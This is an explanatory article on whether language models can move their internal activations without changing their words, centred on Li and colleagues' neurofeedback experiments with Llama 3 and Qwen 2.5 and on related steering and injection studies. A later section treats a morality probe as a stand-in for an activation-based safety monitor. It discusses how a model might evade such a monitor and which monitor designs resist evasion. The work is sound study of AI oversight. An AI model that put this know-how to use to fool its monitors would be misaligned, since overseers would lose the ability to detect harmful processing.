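# Implicit control in large language models: how unwritten internal activations are moved, and what they do to the text

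## How an activation can influence text without being written

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token (a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark) at a time. For every token it reads or generates, the network computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and only a small part of the information in them appears in the text. Implicit control means moving these activations in a chosen direction, in response to an instruction, without changing the words of the answer. Related research examines whether activations that never appear as words change what the model writes later.

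Much of the interest in implicit control comes from safety research. Some proposed safeguards monitor a model's activations instead of its text, on the assumption that deceptive or harmful processing leaves detectable signs in them. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025) warn in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations* that a model able to shift its own activations might evade such a monitor. How seriously to take this warning depends on how a model's activations relate to the text it produces.

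### One token from start to finish

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer has a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. Its first step, the embedding, turns each input token into a vector, or list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running vector that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. The term comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which describes the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. For example, the Gaperon model described in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which has the same design as the Llama models, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token.

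Each layer makes two additions to the stream. The attention heads go first. For the token at position *i*, each head takes a weighted mix of information from the residual streams of that token and all earlier ones, and adds the result to the stream at *i*. Then a small network known as an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on one position at a time, adds its own output. Li and colleagues write the two steps like this, leaving out some rescaling:

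$$h_i' = h_i^{(l-1)} + \sum_{a} \mathrm{ATTN}_a\big(h_i^{(l-1)};\ \{h_j^{(l-1)}\}_{j \le i}\big)$$

$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i' + \mathrm{MLP}(h_i')$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the residual stream at position *i* after layer *l*, and the sum runs over the attention heads. Layers only add to the stream, so information stays there until a later layer cancels it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that certain neurons and heads do this.

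After the last layer comes the conversion back into words. The network multiplies the final vector at the last position, $h$, by a matrix that holds one row $w_k$ for each token in the vocabulary. Each product $z_k = w_k \cdot h$ is a raw score, or logit, for one candidate token. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

A separate procedure, the decoder, picks one token, often by a random draw weighted by these probabilities. The chosen token then joins the context for the next step, and the cycle repeats (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026, *The Token Not Taken*).

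With a vocabulary of 50,000, one sampled token conveys at most about 16 bits. In a model the size of Gaperon, the residual stream at that position contains 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, counting one vector per layer. These numbers overlap a good deal from layer to layer, so the comparison is rough, but the room for unwritten information is large. Not all of the stream affects the next token, either. Elhage and colleagues found that the embedding and unembedding matrices both mostly use a small fraction of the stream's dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to store other things. A change to $h$ that lies nearly at right angles to all the rows $w_k$ barely alters the scores.

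### Same words, different activations

Identical outputs don't imply identical activations. Suppose a model reads "A letter to my landlord" in one run and "A letter to my sister" in another, and in both runs the next sentence is "I will call you tomorrow." The token "tomorrow" has the same embedding both times, but from the first attention layer on, the heads at that position can mix in information from the opening line, and the two residual streams diverge.

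Almost any change to a prompt will change the activations, so a difference alone proves very little. An experiment on implicit control has to show that the activations moved along a direction the experimenter chose beforehand, and towards the side the instruction specified.

Attention also carries information forward to later words. According to *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), the residual stream is the only channel through which the parts of a standard transformer communicate across layers and positions. An attention head in layer *l* at a later position reads an earlier token's stream as it was after layer *l* − 1. Information can therefore travel from a middle layer at one token to a middle layer at a later token, and from there into the later token's scores, without passing through the word the model produced at the first position. In practice, the software stores the quantities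 that attention needs from earlier tokens in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them.

The last layer's output is used only to choose the next token, because no further layer exists to read it at another position. A signal can therefore fade out before the last layer, leaving the next token unchanged, and still be available to later ones. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, writes that a representation that has faded by the final layer "has effectively no effect on the model's output". The architecture supports this claim for the next token, but it doesn't determine whether the copy in the middle layers affects later tokens.

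Researchers have known for some years that models use this route. *Future Lens* (2023) describes attempts to predict tokens several places ahead from a single activation vector of GPT-J-6B. *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) cites several results showing that such predictions work to some extent, and considers two explanations. In the first, called pre-caching, the model computes information that is useless for the current token because it will be useful later. In the second, called breadcrumbs, the information that helps predict the current token also happens to help with later ones.

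To distinguish these accounts, Wu and colleagues trained small two-layer transformers on an artificial task. The correct output at a position was sometimes the current input and sometimes a sum of sines of the ten previous inputs. The efficient solution is to compute each sine when its input arrives, before it is useful, and add up the results later. Ordinary training led to this solution. They then changed the training so that errors at later positions could no longer adjust the computations at earlier ones. In the version of the task where the output always depended on the ten previous inputs, the error rose from 0.0074 to 1.26, the same as for a model that always outputs zero. On natural language, GPT-2 showed little pre-caching, and a model with 2.8 billion parameters showed a small but real amount. All of these models are tiny by current standards. In both accounts, later computation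 draws on activations at earlier positions, which matters more here than which account is right.

### Directions and ways of measuring them

A vector of 4,096 numbers marks a point in a 4,096-dimensional space, and a direction in that space is also a list of 4,096 numbers. Some directions correspond to properties a person would recognise, such as whether a sentence is positive or negative in tone, but many do not. The target axis of an experiment is the direction along which the model is asked to move its activation.

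The projection of an activation onto a direction is a number that measures how far the activation lies along that direction. We calculate it by multiplying the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adding the results. In an invented three-dimensional example, the projection of the activation (3, 1, −2) onto the direction (0.6, 0.8, 0) is 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−2) × 0 = 2.6.

One way to find a direction worth measuring is to train a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict a property such as sentiment from activations. The weights of a linear probe are a direction. Wu and colleagues point out that a probe can overstate what the activations contain if the classifier learns to do the task by itself. Even a probe that works shows only that the information is present, and the model may not use it.

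A concept vector is the average activation for one concept minus the average for unrelated concepts. Lindsey prompted the model with "Tell me about" followed by a word, recorded the activations on the token just before the model's answer, and subtracted the mean over other words. The subtraction should remove what is common to answering any such request and leave what is particular to the word, such as "bread".

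A steering vector is a vector that a researcher adds to the activations in order to change the output:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the vector and $\alpha$ its strength. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, built theirs from pairs of prompts, one asking the model to talk about a concept and the other asking it to talk about anything, and extracted the main direction of difference between the two. A concept vector can do the same job. Projecting onto it measures the concept, and adding it pushes the model towards the concept. There are limits to how hard one can push, and Lindsey reports that at high enough strengths the models often produce garbled text.

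A prefill is text that the experimenter inserts into the model's answer instead of what the model would have written. The network computes activations for these tokens in the same way as for tokens it generates.

The logit lens applies the final conversion directly to the residual stream at a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. This gives next-token probabilities for that layer, so a researcher can track how a candidate word's probability changes from layer to layer. To compare models of different sizes, researchers give a layer's position as a percentage of all the layers, called its relative depth. Layer 16 of 32 and layer 40 of 80 are both at 50 per cent.

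Finally, an experiment needs a measure of how far an instruction moved the projections. The usual one is Cohen's *d*, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

$$d = \frac{\bar{a}_1 - \bar{a}_0}{s_{\text{pooled}}}, \qquad s_{\text{pooled}} = \sqrt{\frac{(n_1-1)s_1^2 + (n_0-1)s_0^2}{n_1+n_0-2}}$$

In an invented example, four sentences have projections of 2, 4, 4 and 6 when the instruction is to move up the target axis, and four have projections of 1, 2, 4 and 5 when it is to move down. The averages are 4 and 3, a difference of 1. The squared distances from each group's average add up to 8 and 10, so the pooled variance is (8 + 10) / 6 = 3 and its square root is about 1.73. *d* is therefore 1 / 1.73, or roughly 0.58. A positive value means the activations moved in the instructed direction.

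Eight measurements are far too few to establish an effect. By the standard error formula that Li and colleagues use, the 95 per cent interval around this invented 0.58 runs from about −0.84 to 1.99, which includes zero. With a hundred measurements in each group, the same *d* would have an interval of about 0.29 to 0.86. *d* also depends on the spread of the projections. If the sentences were more alike and the standard deviation fell by half, *d* would double even though the activations had moved no further. A large *d* means that two sets of projections are easy to tell apart, but it doesn't measure how much the words would change.

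### Two questions that need different evidence

Researchers sometimes confuse whether an instruction can move an activation while the text stays fixed with whether an unwritten activation changes later text.

Experiments with prefilled answers test whether an instruction can move the activations. The experimenter gives an instruction, supplies the answer token by token and records the projections. At each position the network still computes probabilities for the next token, but the experimenter ignores them and inserts the prepared token. The output is therefore fixed, so even a very large *d* is no evidence that the movement affects the text. Lindsey also objects that if a prompt asks for a certain kind of sentence, the activations may shift merely because the network is preparing to output that kind of sentence, which the prefill then overwrites.

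Answering the second question requires the reverse arrangement, in which the earlier text stays the same, the activations underneath it are changed, and something later is free to vary. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did this with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. While the model processed a fixed first exchange, they added a steering vector to layers 21 to 42 for one of nine concepts, including death, music and bread. They then removed the vector, leaving only its traces in the key-value cache, asked the model whether someone had injected a concept, and measured the probability of "yes" as the next word.

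Without further explanation in the prompt, the injection raised that probability only from 0.2 to 0.3 per cent. When the prompt included the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document on how a transformer could in principle access its earlier states, the injection raised it from about 0.8 to 39.9 per cent. The visible text was the same with and without the injection, so the difference must come from the altered activations. The logit lens showed the signal appearing around layer 48, peaking near layer 60 and dropping sharply in the last two or three layers, so a reader of the output alone would have underestimated it.

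The effect does not seem to be mostly noise that tipped the model towards "yes". Random vectors of the same size had almost no effect, and answers to plain factual questions moved by less than 0.2 percentage points. The model could also pick the injected concept from a shuffled list well above chance, although it never identified cats or bread. But answers to trick questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by as much as 25.8 points. The results also depend heavily on wording and on the model. In Llama-3.3-70B, adding the same document reduced accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 per cent. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues concede that the injected concept may persist and influence the answer without any real recognition. This possibility seriously weakens a case for introspection, but it matters much less for the narrower claim here, because under either explanation an unwritten activation changed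 a later output.

Lindsey found a compatible result in Anthropic's Claude models. The model read a sentence and was asked to name a word that came to mind, but Lindsey prefilled its answer with a random word. When asked in the next turn whether it had meant to say that word, the model usually called it an accident. Some models, especially Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, did so less often when Lindsey added the word's concept vector to the activations on the earlier sentence. The vector's position in the context mattered, because adding it only after the prefill did not have a similar effect.

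Neither experiment addresses the first question, because a researcher set the activations and no instruction was involved. The experiments also provide little evidence about how large an instruction's effect would be, since a vector added across a third of a network's layers may be much stronger than anything an instruction produces.

It is hard to show that an instruction affects the text through the activations it moves. An instruction might move the activations during a prefilled sentence, and the model's free continuation might then differ. But the instruction is still in the context, and attention heads at later positions can attend to it directly, so the activations on the prefilled sentence may have contributed nothing. To show that they did contribute, the experimenter would have to cancel the movement on those tokens, or block attention to them, and see whether the difference in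 the continuation disappears.

### Two comparisons under one name

The words "implicit" and "explicit" cause a similar muddle when it comes to strength, since they can refer to two quite separate comparisons.

One comparison is between fixed text and freely written text. Li and colleagues call control explicit when the model writes its own sentence and implicit when the experimenter supplies it. Both conditions start from the same written instruction, and the outcome is the projection of the activations onto the target axis. When the model writes freely, each token it generates comes back as input, so a sentence about kindness will move the activations towards kindness whether or not the network could have moved them unaided. The gap between the conditions is therefore an estimate of how much the words help.

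The other comparison is between activations chosen by a researcher and a written prompt. Someone who wants more cheerful answers can ask for them in the prompt, which is the explicit method, or add a steering vector without asking, which is the implicit method. The outcome is usually a feature of the finished text, such as how cheerful a rater finds it.

An instruction followed by a prefilled sentence thus counts as implicit in the first comparison, but the same instruction would count as explicit in the second. If free writing moves the projections further than fixed text does, we still can't tell whether prompts work better than steering vectors. The two comparisons also use different units, and relating a *d* of 2 on some axis in layer 20 to a rise of 20 percentage points in cheerful answers would take an experiment that records both in the same runs.

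## The neurofeedback experiment in Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5

Li and colleagues took their test of implicit control from neuroscience. In neurofeedback, a person sees a running measure of their own brain activity and tries to change it. In a fear-reduction study, for example, a volunteer might look at pictures of spiders while a computer converts recordings of their brain activity into a single fear score. The volunteer tries to lower the score with any mental strategy that works, such as imagining lovely spiders.

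The researchers gave each model a prompt containing a series of sentences, each followed by a score that reflected the model's own activations on that sentence. In a final message, they asked for behaviour matching one of the scores. Unlike a human volunteer watching a screen, the model got only one attempt and no feedback on it. The examples showed which sentences went with which score, but did not include any attempts at control.

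The experiment covered seven open models. Four are from Meta's Llama 3 series, with 1, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and three are from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 series, with roughly 1, 3 and 7 billion. All seven had gone through instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows requests.

### From a sentence to a score

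The sentences came from ETHICS, a public dataset of everyday moral situations. Each sentence is a first-person account of something the speaker did or meant to do, which human annotators labeled acceptable or unacceptable. Li and colleagues sampled 1,200 sentences, using 600 to find directions in activation space and the other 600 for the trials.

To score sentence *i* at layer *l*, they averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in the sentence, projected the average onto the target axis $w^l$, and compared the result with a threshold:

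$$\bar{h}_i^{\,l} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} h_{i,t}^{\,l}, \qquad a_i^{\,l} = w^l \cdot \bar{h}_i^{\,l}, \qquad y_i^{\,l} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } a_i^{\,l} > \theta^{\,l}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and $\theta^{\,l}$ is the median projection, so half the sentences get label 1 and half get label 0. For example, if four sentences had projections of −1.2, 0.4, 0.9 and 3.1, the median would be 0.65 and the labels would be 0, 0, 1 and 1.

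This procedure discards a lot of information. The third and fourth sentences get the same label although one lies much further along the axis, and averaging removes any record of where in a sentence the activations were high or low. To check whether the coarse labels mattered, the researchers also used an eight-level score, with four levels on each side of zero, and got similar results.

### Axes with and without a meaning

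A model might be able to move its activations much more easily along some directions than others, so the choice of axis matters a lot. Li and colleagues suspected that the ease depends on whether the direction means something and how much the activations naturally vary along it. They used a different kind of axis to study each property.

The meaningful axis comes from logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no label from a list of numbers. It estimates the probability that a sentence is morally acceptable as

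$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \bar{h} + b)}}$$

and adjusts the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ until the predictions fit the human labels as well as possible. The list of weights is the axis, and each layer has its own. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a classifier can nearly always separate 600 points perfectly, even if someone assigned the labels at random. It was therefore sensible to run the trials on different sentences, since an axis fitted to accidents of the first 600 would tell us little about the second.

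The scores along this axis describe the network's activations and can differ from the human labels. If a sentence describes something unkind but the network's activations on it fall on the "acceptable" side of the median, the prompt shows the score for the acceptable side. The scores still correlate with the human labels, and *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) raises the objection that an outside observer could work out the target from the text alone.

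The other axes come from principal component analysis, which ignores the human labels. The first principal component is the direction along which the activations of the 600 sentences vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones. The experiment used components 1, 2, 4, 8, 32, 128 and 512. Most of them overlap little, if at all, with the morality axis, so they have no clear meaning.

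Interpreting a model's failure to control component 512 calls for some caution, because this direction may reflect little more than the particular sentences in the sample. Six hundred points can vary along at most 599 independent directions once we subtract their average, so component 512 is near the end of the list. The sentences hardly differ along it, and a fresh sample would probably give a quite different 512th component.

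### One prompt in three versions

Every task begins with a message telling the model that it will do a classification task and describing the score as "the score of the activation of your brain when speaking each sentence". In each of the examples that follow, the user's message is just "Say something", and the assistant replies with a sentence, followed by its score, 0 or 1, in brackets. The user's message is deliberately bland because a request such as "say something that is immoral" would reveal the axis.

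In a sample prompt from Li and colleagues, a reply about lying to protect someone's feelings gets a 1, and a reply condemning theft gets a 0. The model has to infer the rule behind such scores from up to 256 examples.

In the reporting task, the prompt ends with a new sentence and an open bracket where the score should go. Without having the model generate any text, the researchers compare its logits for the tokens "1" and "0" at that point and count the answer as 1 if the logit for "1" is at least as high. The task measures whether the model can tell which side of the median a sentence falls on.

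The control tasks add one more user message after the examples. It announces an imitation task and tells the model to imitate the behaviour of label 0, or of label 1, without copying any of the examples. What happens next determines the kind of control:

- In explicit control, the model writes its own reply, one token at a time, and every token it writes becomes part of its input.
- In implicit control, the researchers insert a sentence that they have drawn at random from the dataset, and the model has no say in the words. Their sample prompt uses "Helping others is a positive action."

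In both cases they average the activations over the reply, project the average onto the target axis, and compare runs where the model was told to imitate label 1 with runs where it was told to imitate label 0. Because the sentence is random, it may fit the instruction or conflict with it. For example, a model told to imitate the "immoral" label may have to process a sentence about helping others.

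The word "control" can suggest more than this procedure involves. The model is instructed to give a certain kind of reply, not to change its activations while the text stays fixed, and in the implicit condition it can't write that reply. Part of any shift in activations could therefore come from the model preparing a sentence that it never produces, an objection Lindsey raised about prompts of this type. Such a shift would still count as implicit control in the sense used here, because an instruction moved the activations in a specified direction while the words stayed fixed. But it would be much weaker evidence that the model can manage its internal states.

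### Settings, repetitions and swapped labels

Li and colleagues varied the layer, the number of examples and the axis independently. They tested five layers in each model, at relative depths of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. In Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, the first, middle and last of these are layers 1, 16 and 32. The number of examples was 0, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 or 256. The eight axes were the morality axis and seven principal components. A full grid has 5 × 9 × 8 = 360 settings for each model in each kind of control, and they ran each setting 100 times with randomly sampled sentences.

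The setting with no examples is a useful baseline because "imitate label 1" doesn't define any direction there, so the prompt gives no information about which way the activations should move.

The labels bring a problem of their own. The digits 0 and 1 are ordinary tokens with associations from training, and a model may link 1 with "yes", "true" or "good". An instruction containing the digit 1 could then push the activations towards the moral side even if the model had learned nothing from the examples. To rule this out, the researchers swapped the labels between two groups of sentences, A and B:

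| Label of group A | Label of group B | Instruction | Group the model should imitate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | imitate label 0 | A |
| 1 | 0 | imitate label 0 | B |
| 0 | 1 | imitate label 1 | B |
| 1 | 0 | imitate label 1 | A |

Each digit points to each group equally often. If the digit 1 pushes the activations towards group A regardless of the examples, it helps in the last row and hurts in the third, and the two effects cancel. Any remaining effect must depend on which sentences carried which label.

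### Reporting the score of a new sentence

In Llama-3.1-8B, reporting accuracy rose and cross-entropy fell as the number of examples grew. Cross-entropy is the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model assigned to the correct label, so confident mistakes raise it the most. A model that always assigned both labels equal probability would score about 0.69.

Accuracy on the morality axis rose quickly and then levelled off, above the accuracy for the principal components. The model reported earlier components more accurately than later ones. So an axis's meaning and how much activations naturally vary along it both seem to help. They don't explain everything, since accuracy on the same component also varied between layers, and the component's overlap with other axes couldn't explain that variation.

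Li and colleagues compared the models with an ideal observer, a logistic regression with access to all the activations, to see how much the models could improve. A linear classifier suits this task because the label is set by a threshold along one direction. The regression did much better than the models, so the activations contain the information needed to give the score, but the models' answers reflect only part of it.

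The shortfall may come partly from ambiguity in the examples rather than from limits on what the model can access. In a space of thousands of dimensions, many directions fit 256 labelled sentences, so even a network with perfect access to its own activations would have to guess which direction the researchers had chosen. How much of the gap this ambiguity explains depends on how many examples the ideal observer learned from.

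Another worry about reporting is that a model might simply classify the text. To address this, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) adapted the reporting task to Gemma and Llama models, with scores for which of the model's latent beliefs was dominant, and then altered the activations directly. This should change a report drawn from the internal state but not one drawn from surface patterns. The reports did change, which the study treats as preliminary evidence that models monitor their own states.

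The intervention probably can't show that the model does more than classify the text, because classification also relies on activations. Altering the activations that encode what a sentence is about will change an ordinary classification of the sentence too. The result does show that the reports depend on the altered activations, which a purely behavioural test could not have established.

### Control with free words and with fixed words

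When the models wrote their own replies, the instruction shifted their activations along the morality axis in the instructed direction. Li and colleagues measured this effect as Cohen's *d* between the projections under the two instructions. The effect grew with the number of examples. It was larger for the morality axis than for any principal component, and larger for early principal components than for late ones.

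None of this requires the model to control its activations except through its choice of words, and in the implicit condition it doesn't choose the words.

The general pattern held when the words were fixed, but the effects were much smaller. The researchers conclude that models can sometimes perform implicit control, and that freely written words account for a substantial part of the effect in the explicit condition.

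Suppose each group's projections follow a bell curve and the median lies midway between the two groups' averages. With a *d* of 2, about 84 per cent of the runs that asked for label 1 would end up above the median, compared with 16 per cent of the runs that asked for label 0. With a *d* of 0.3, the figures would be 56 and 44 per cent. These hypothetical values show how a real shift can still leave most sentences on the same side of the median as they would have been without it.

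The size of *d* also depends on how varied the sentences are, which makes the comparison between the two conditions less direct. If the random sentences have projections with a standard deviation of 2, and the instruction raises or lowers every projection by 0.3, the averages differ by 0.6 and *d* is only 0.3, although every sentence moved in the instructed direction. A test that ran each sentence under both instructions and compared its two projections would detect this shift far more easily. In the explicit condition, a model that writes similar moral sentences every time will produce projections with a small standard deviation, and so a large *d*. Part of the gap between explicit and implicit control may therefore come from the difference in standard deviations. This probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the words of a sentence strongly shape its activations, but the ratio of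 the two values of *d* shouldn't be read as the ratio of the distances between the averages.

In the early layers, implicit control was close to zero. Li and colleagues suggest that these layers may fail to understand the instruction or to act on it. The architecture makes either failure likely. At layer 1, a token's residual stream is the token's embedding plus the output of a single layer. The embedding is the same under both instructions, so the instruction and the examples can affect the stream only through one round of attention and one MLP. Explicit control doesn't have this limit, because choosing different words changes the embeddings.

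The measured effect in the early layers is close to zero, but a small real effect could easily go unnoticed. With 100 runs for each instruction, the 95 per cent interval around a *d* of zero extends about 0.28 in both directions.

Control along the morality axis was generally stronger in deeper layers and in larger models. It was also stronger in the Llama 3 models than in Qwen 2.5 models of similar size at the same relative depth. The trend with size is less certain than the trend with depth, because the largest Qwen model tested has 7 billion parameters and the only model above 8 billion is Llama-3.1-70B. Larger models are also usually better at learning a rule from examples and following instructions, so their stronger control might come from a better grasp of what the labels mean rather than from a greater ability to move their activations.

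A dataset about morality could be a special case, because instruction tuning trains models heavily on what is and isn't acceptable. The revised text of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* adds replications on three other datasets: true and false factual statements, happy and sad situations, and statements that measure sycophancy, the tendency to prefer a user's beliefs to the truth. The main findings held up, although performance also depended on the dataset.

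### How precisely the models hit the target

An instruction that moves the activations along the target axis may also move them along many others. A model told to imitate label 1 might write, or prepare to write, something longer, more formal or more emotional, and each of these changes would shift the activations in a different direction. Li and colleagues therefore measured the effect of every prompt on every axis. For axes other than the target, they considered only the size of the shift, because the labels don't specify a direction along those axes.

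They summarised the result as control precision. Write $d_k[PC_g]$ for the effect on component *k* of a prompt that targets component *g*. Then

$$\text{ControlPrecision}(PC_g) = \frac{\left|d_g[PC_g]\right|}{\frac{1}{K}\sum_k \left|d_k[PC_g]\right|}$$

where *K* is the number of components in the average. In an invented case with four components, a prompt has an effect of 0.9 on its target and effects of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.5 on the others. The average is 0.5 and the precision is 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8. A precision of 1 means that the target moved exactly as much as the other components did on average, so the instruction had no special hold on it. (This average includes the target itself. That pulls every value towards 1, but it doesn't change which prompts fall above or below 1.)

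In explicit control, the average precision was above 1 for the tested components from 1 to 32 and below 1 for components 128 and 512. The researchers infer that the space of controllable directions has between 32 and 128 dimensions. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. Implicit control also showed this pattern, but its precision was consistently lower, so a larger share of the movement was in directions other than the target.

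The estimate is rougher than its range suggests, because the two ends are neighbouring components on the list of those tested, and nothing between them was measured. Only five components up to number 32 were tested, so the claim that there are at least 32 controllable dimensions assumes that the untested ones behave like their neighbours. It also assumes that a model could move along each direction independently, though each prompt targeted only one. A precision above 1 is also easy to reach, since the target only has to move slightly more than average, even if the movement is small or in the wrong direction.

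Another result supports the general picture and doesn't depend on this threshold. The prompts that target an early component are usually the best at moving it, as Li and colleagues report, but a late component usually moves more under prompts that target some other axis. The labels therefore seem to give the model little it can use to control the late components, and any movement in them is mostly a side effect of broader changes.

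The conference version, published at NeurIPS 2025, emphasizes these limits more. In its abstract, Li and colleagues refer to a "limited degree of metacognition" (metacognition is the ability to monitor and regulate one's own processing). They now conclude that models can monitor "only a small subset" of their activations, whereas they wrote "a subset" in the earlier version.

Similarly, neuroscientists have found that animals and people learn to control a feedback signal more readily when it depends on patterns their brain activity already tends to follow. With enough practice, though, both have learned to control single neurons. Li and colleagues point out that such training usually lasts hours or days, long enough for connections between neurons to change, whereas their models learned only from examples in a prompt, with their parameters fixed. A model trained on its own scores might learn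 to control directions that it can't control from examples alone, but the experiment didn't test this.

### How the effect builds up through the layers

The residual stream passes through every layer, so a direction found at one layer can be used to measure activations at all the others. Li and colleagues used prompts that targeted the morality axis of a particular layer in Llama-3.1-8B, and projected the residual stream at every layer onto that axis. The effect rose gradually up to the target layer and then stayed roughly level, but effects on axes from the middle of the network fell sharply in the last layer. Explicit and implicit control both followed this pattern, except that implicit control showed no plateau when the target was layer 1.

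The gradual rise is consistent with many layers each adding a little to the instruction's effect. But some of the rise may come from the representation turning towards the axis, rather than from growth in that effect. An axis fitted at layer 16 is the best direction for separating acceptable from unacceptable at that layer, and the network may encode the same distinction along a somewhat different direction at layer 5.

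The plateau is less surprising, since whatever one layer adds to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer cancels it. This alone doesn't keep *d* constant, though, because *d* measures the shift relative to the spread of projections at each layer. If later layers increase that spread, the shift has to grow in proportion for *d* to stay the same.

The researchers suggest that the drop at the end occurs because components in the last layer actively erase the control signal. This is plausible, but *d* would also fall if the last layer left the shift intact and greatly increased the spread of the projections. The last layer could also convert the distinction into another form. It prepares scores for the next token, and the directions useful for that may differ from those that middle layers use to represent morality. In general, control measured on each layer's own axis grew with depth,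 and the last layer was one of the five layers measured, so a signal that vanishes from the layer-16 axis may still be present along a different one.

The drop in the last layer makes it less likely that the mid-layer signal feeds straight into the choice of the next token, because little of it remains along the axis the researchers tracked when the network computes its next-token scores. The instruction may still have changed those scores, since layers between the target and the end could have read the signal and written something else in response. In the implicit condition, the scores had no effect on the reply anyway, because the researchers supplied every word of it. Later tokens could also still read the signal in the middle layers despite the drop.

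Li and colleagues did not let the models continue writing after the inserted sentence, so we cannot tell from their results whether the shifted activations would have changed later text.

### The morality axis as a stand-in for a safety monitor

The morality axis is a linear probe, and a simple activation-based monitor for immoral content could be one too. Li and colleagues therefore treat control along the axis as a small-scale test of whether a model could evade such a monitor. In explicit control, a model would evade it by choosing words that score as moral, while in implicit control it would make its activations score as moral even as it processed words that normally score as immoral. They consider implicit control more deceptive and more serious.

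The most striking result comes from the less serious case, in which the model writes its own sentences. Llama-3.1-70B sometimes pushed the projections, in both directions, beyond the range seen without any instruction. The prompt did not ask for extreme values, and the researchers expect that one that did could push the activations further. Word choice could also explain this result. The ETHICS dataset consists of ordinary scenes, many only mildly good or bad, and a model that imitates the moral ones may write something more plainly virtuous than any sentence in the dataset.

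Implicit control also has to be strong enough to change what a monitor flags. A monitor raises an alarm when a projection crosses a threshold, so a shift that is small compared with the natural differences between sentences would mainly affect sentences already near the threshold. The reported results show how far the two instructions separate the projections, but not how often a monitor with a realistic threshold would have missed an immoral sentence.

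The models could aim at the axis only because someone had used their own activations to label sentences in the prompt with scores. A model in ordinary use would not have these labels. Li and colleagues compare their method to a white-box attack, in which the attacker can see inside the model. The comparison fits a person who uses the activations or the monitor's outputs to write prompts that defeat the monitor, but it fits less well with a model that sets out to deceive its developers, unless the monitor's outputs appear in the model's context or are used in its training.

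The researchers expect evasion in practice to fall between their two conditions, and closer to explicit control. A real model could choose among many wordings, but it couldn't choose them solely to evade the monitor if its developers also read the text. The researchers advise building monitors on directions that are hard for models to control. This is difficult to do, because in their results the axis with the clearest meaning was also the easiest to control. A monitor for immoral content has to track whatever the network uses to represent morality. Building it on a late principal component instead would make it harder to manipulate but largely useless for detecting anything.

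## The same test with the scoring rule hidden from the model

Li and colleagues gave their models labelled example sentences, and anyone who reads the examples can guess what the labels stand for. *In-Context Neurofeedback* explains why this matters and describes a test without that clue. The model repeats the same sentence, is given only a number after each repetition, and has to raise it without being told what the number measures.

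### Privileged access

In philosophy of mind, privileged access is the special way people have of knowing their own mental states. You can tell that you are hungry without watching your own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from your face or from what you say. *In-Context Neurofeedback* adapts the idea to language models. A model has strict privileged access to a quantity if

- an outside observer who has only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity, and
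- the model can access it, because its internal states encode it.

Sampling temperature, which controls how random the decoder's choices are, shows why the first condition is needed. In one experiment, a model wrote a sentence and then correctly reported its own temperature. Song and colleagues later found that the model's reports followed the style of the sentence. Whatever the real setting, the model usually reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model could infer the temperature just as well from the same text, so the report, though it looked like introspection, didn't require any inside information.

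This definition of privilege excludes only observers who have only the conversation to read. Someone who also had a copy of the network could recompute every activation from the text.

### The objection in four steps

The argument against reading the earlier implicit-control result as privileged control runs as follows:

1. The labelled examples reveal the target. If kind sentences carry a 1 and cruel ones a 0, a reader can work out that the labels track morality.
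2. A model instructed to imitate label 1 plans a sentence that fits.
3. The plan shows in the activations even when the experimenter inserts other words.
4. The activations can therefore shift towards the target without the model using any information about its internal states.

When the model writes freely, the change in its activations has a simpler explanation, because writing a sentence that fits the label moves the activations by itself. The researchers call this the trivial mechanism. They contrast it with a metacognitive mechanism, in which the model uses privileged information about the probe's direction to change its activations.

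Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues (2026) found in *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* that step 1 can hold even for directions with no clear meaning, where it is less obvious than for morality. Five open models took turns writing sentences to raise or lower a score. The score came from the writing model's own activations in some sessions and from another model's activations in the rest. The researchers designed most of the 42 scores to be hard to guess from the words. On their scale, 100 points cover nearly the whole range of scores for a reference set of ordinary sentences.

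After 20 turns, Gemma-4-31B had moved its own scores by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, while the other three models had moved theirs by no more than a point. But the two successful models moved other models' scores by similar amounts. They had no access to those models' activations, so they must have learned which sentences worked from the sentences and scores in the conversation, even though they would struggle to describe the scoring rule.

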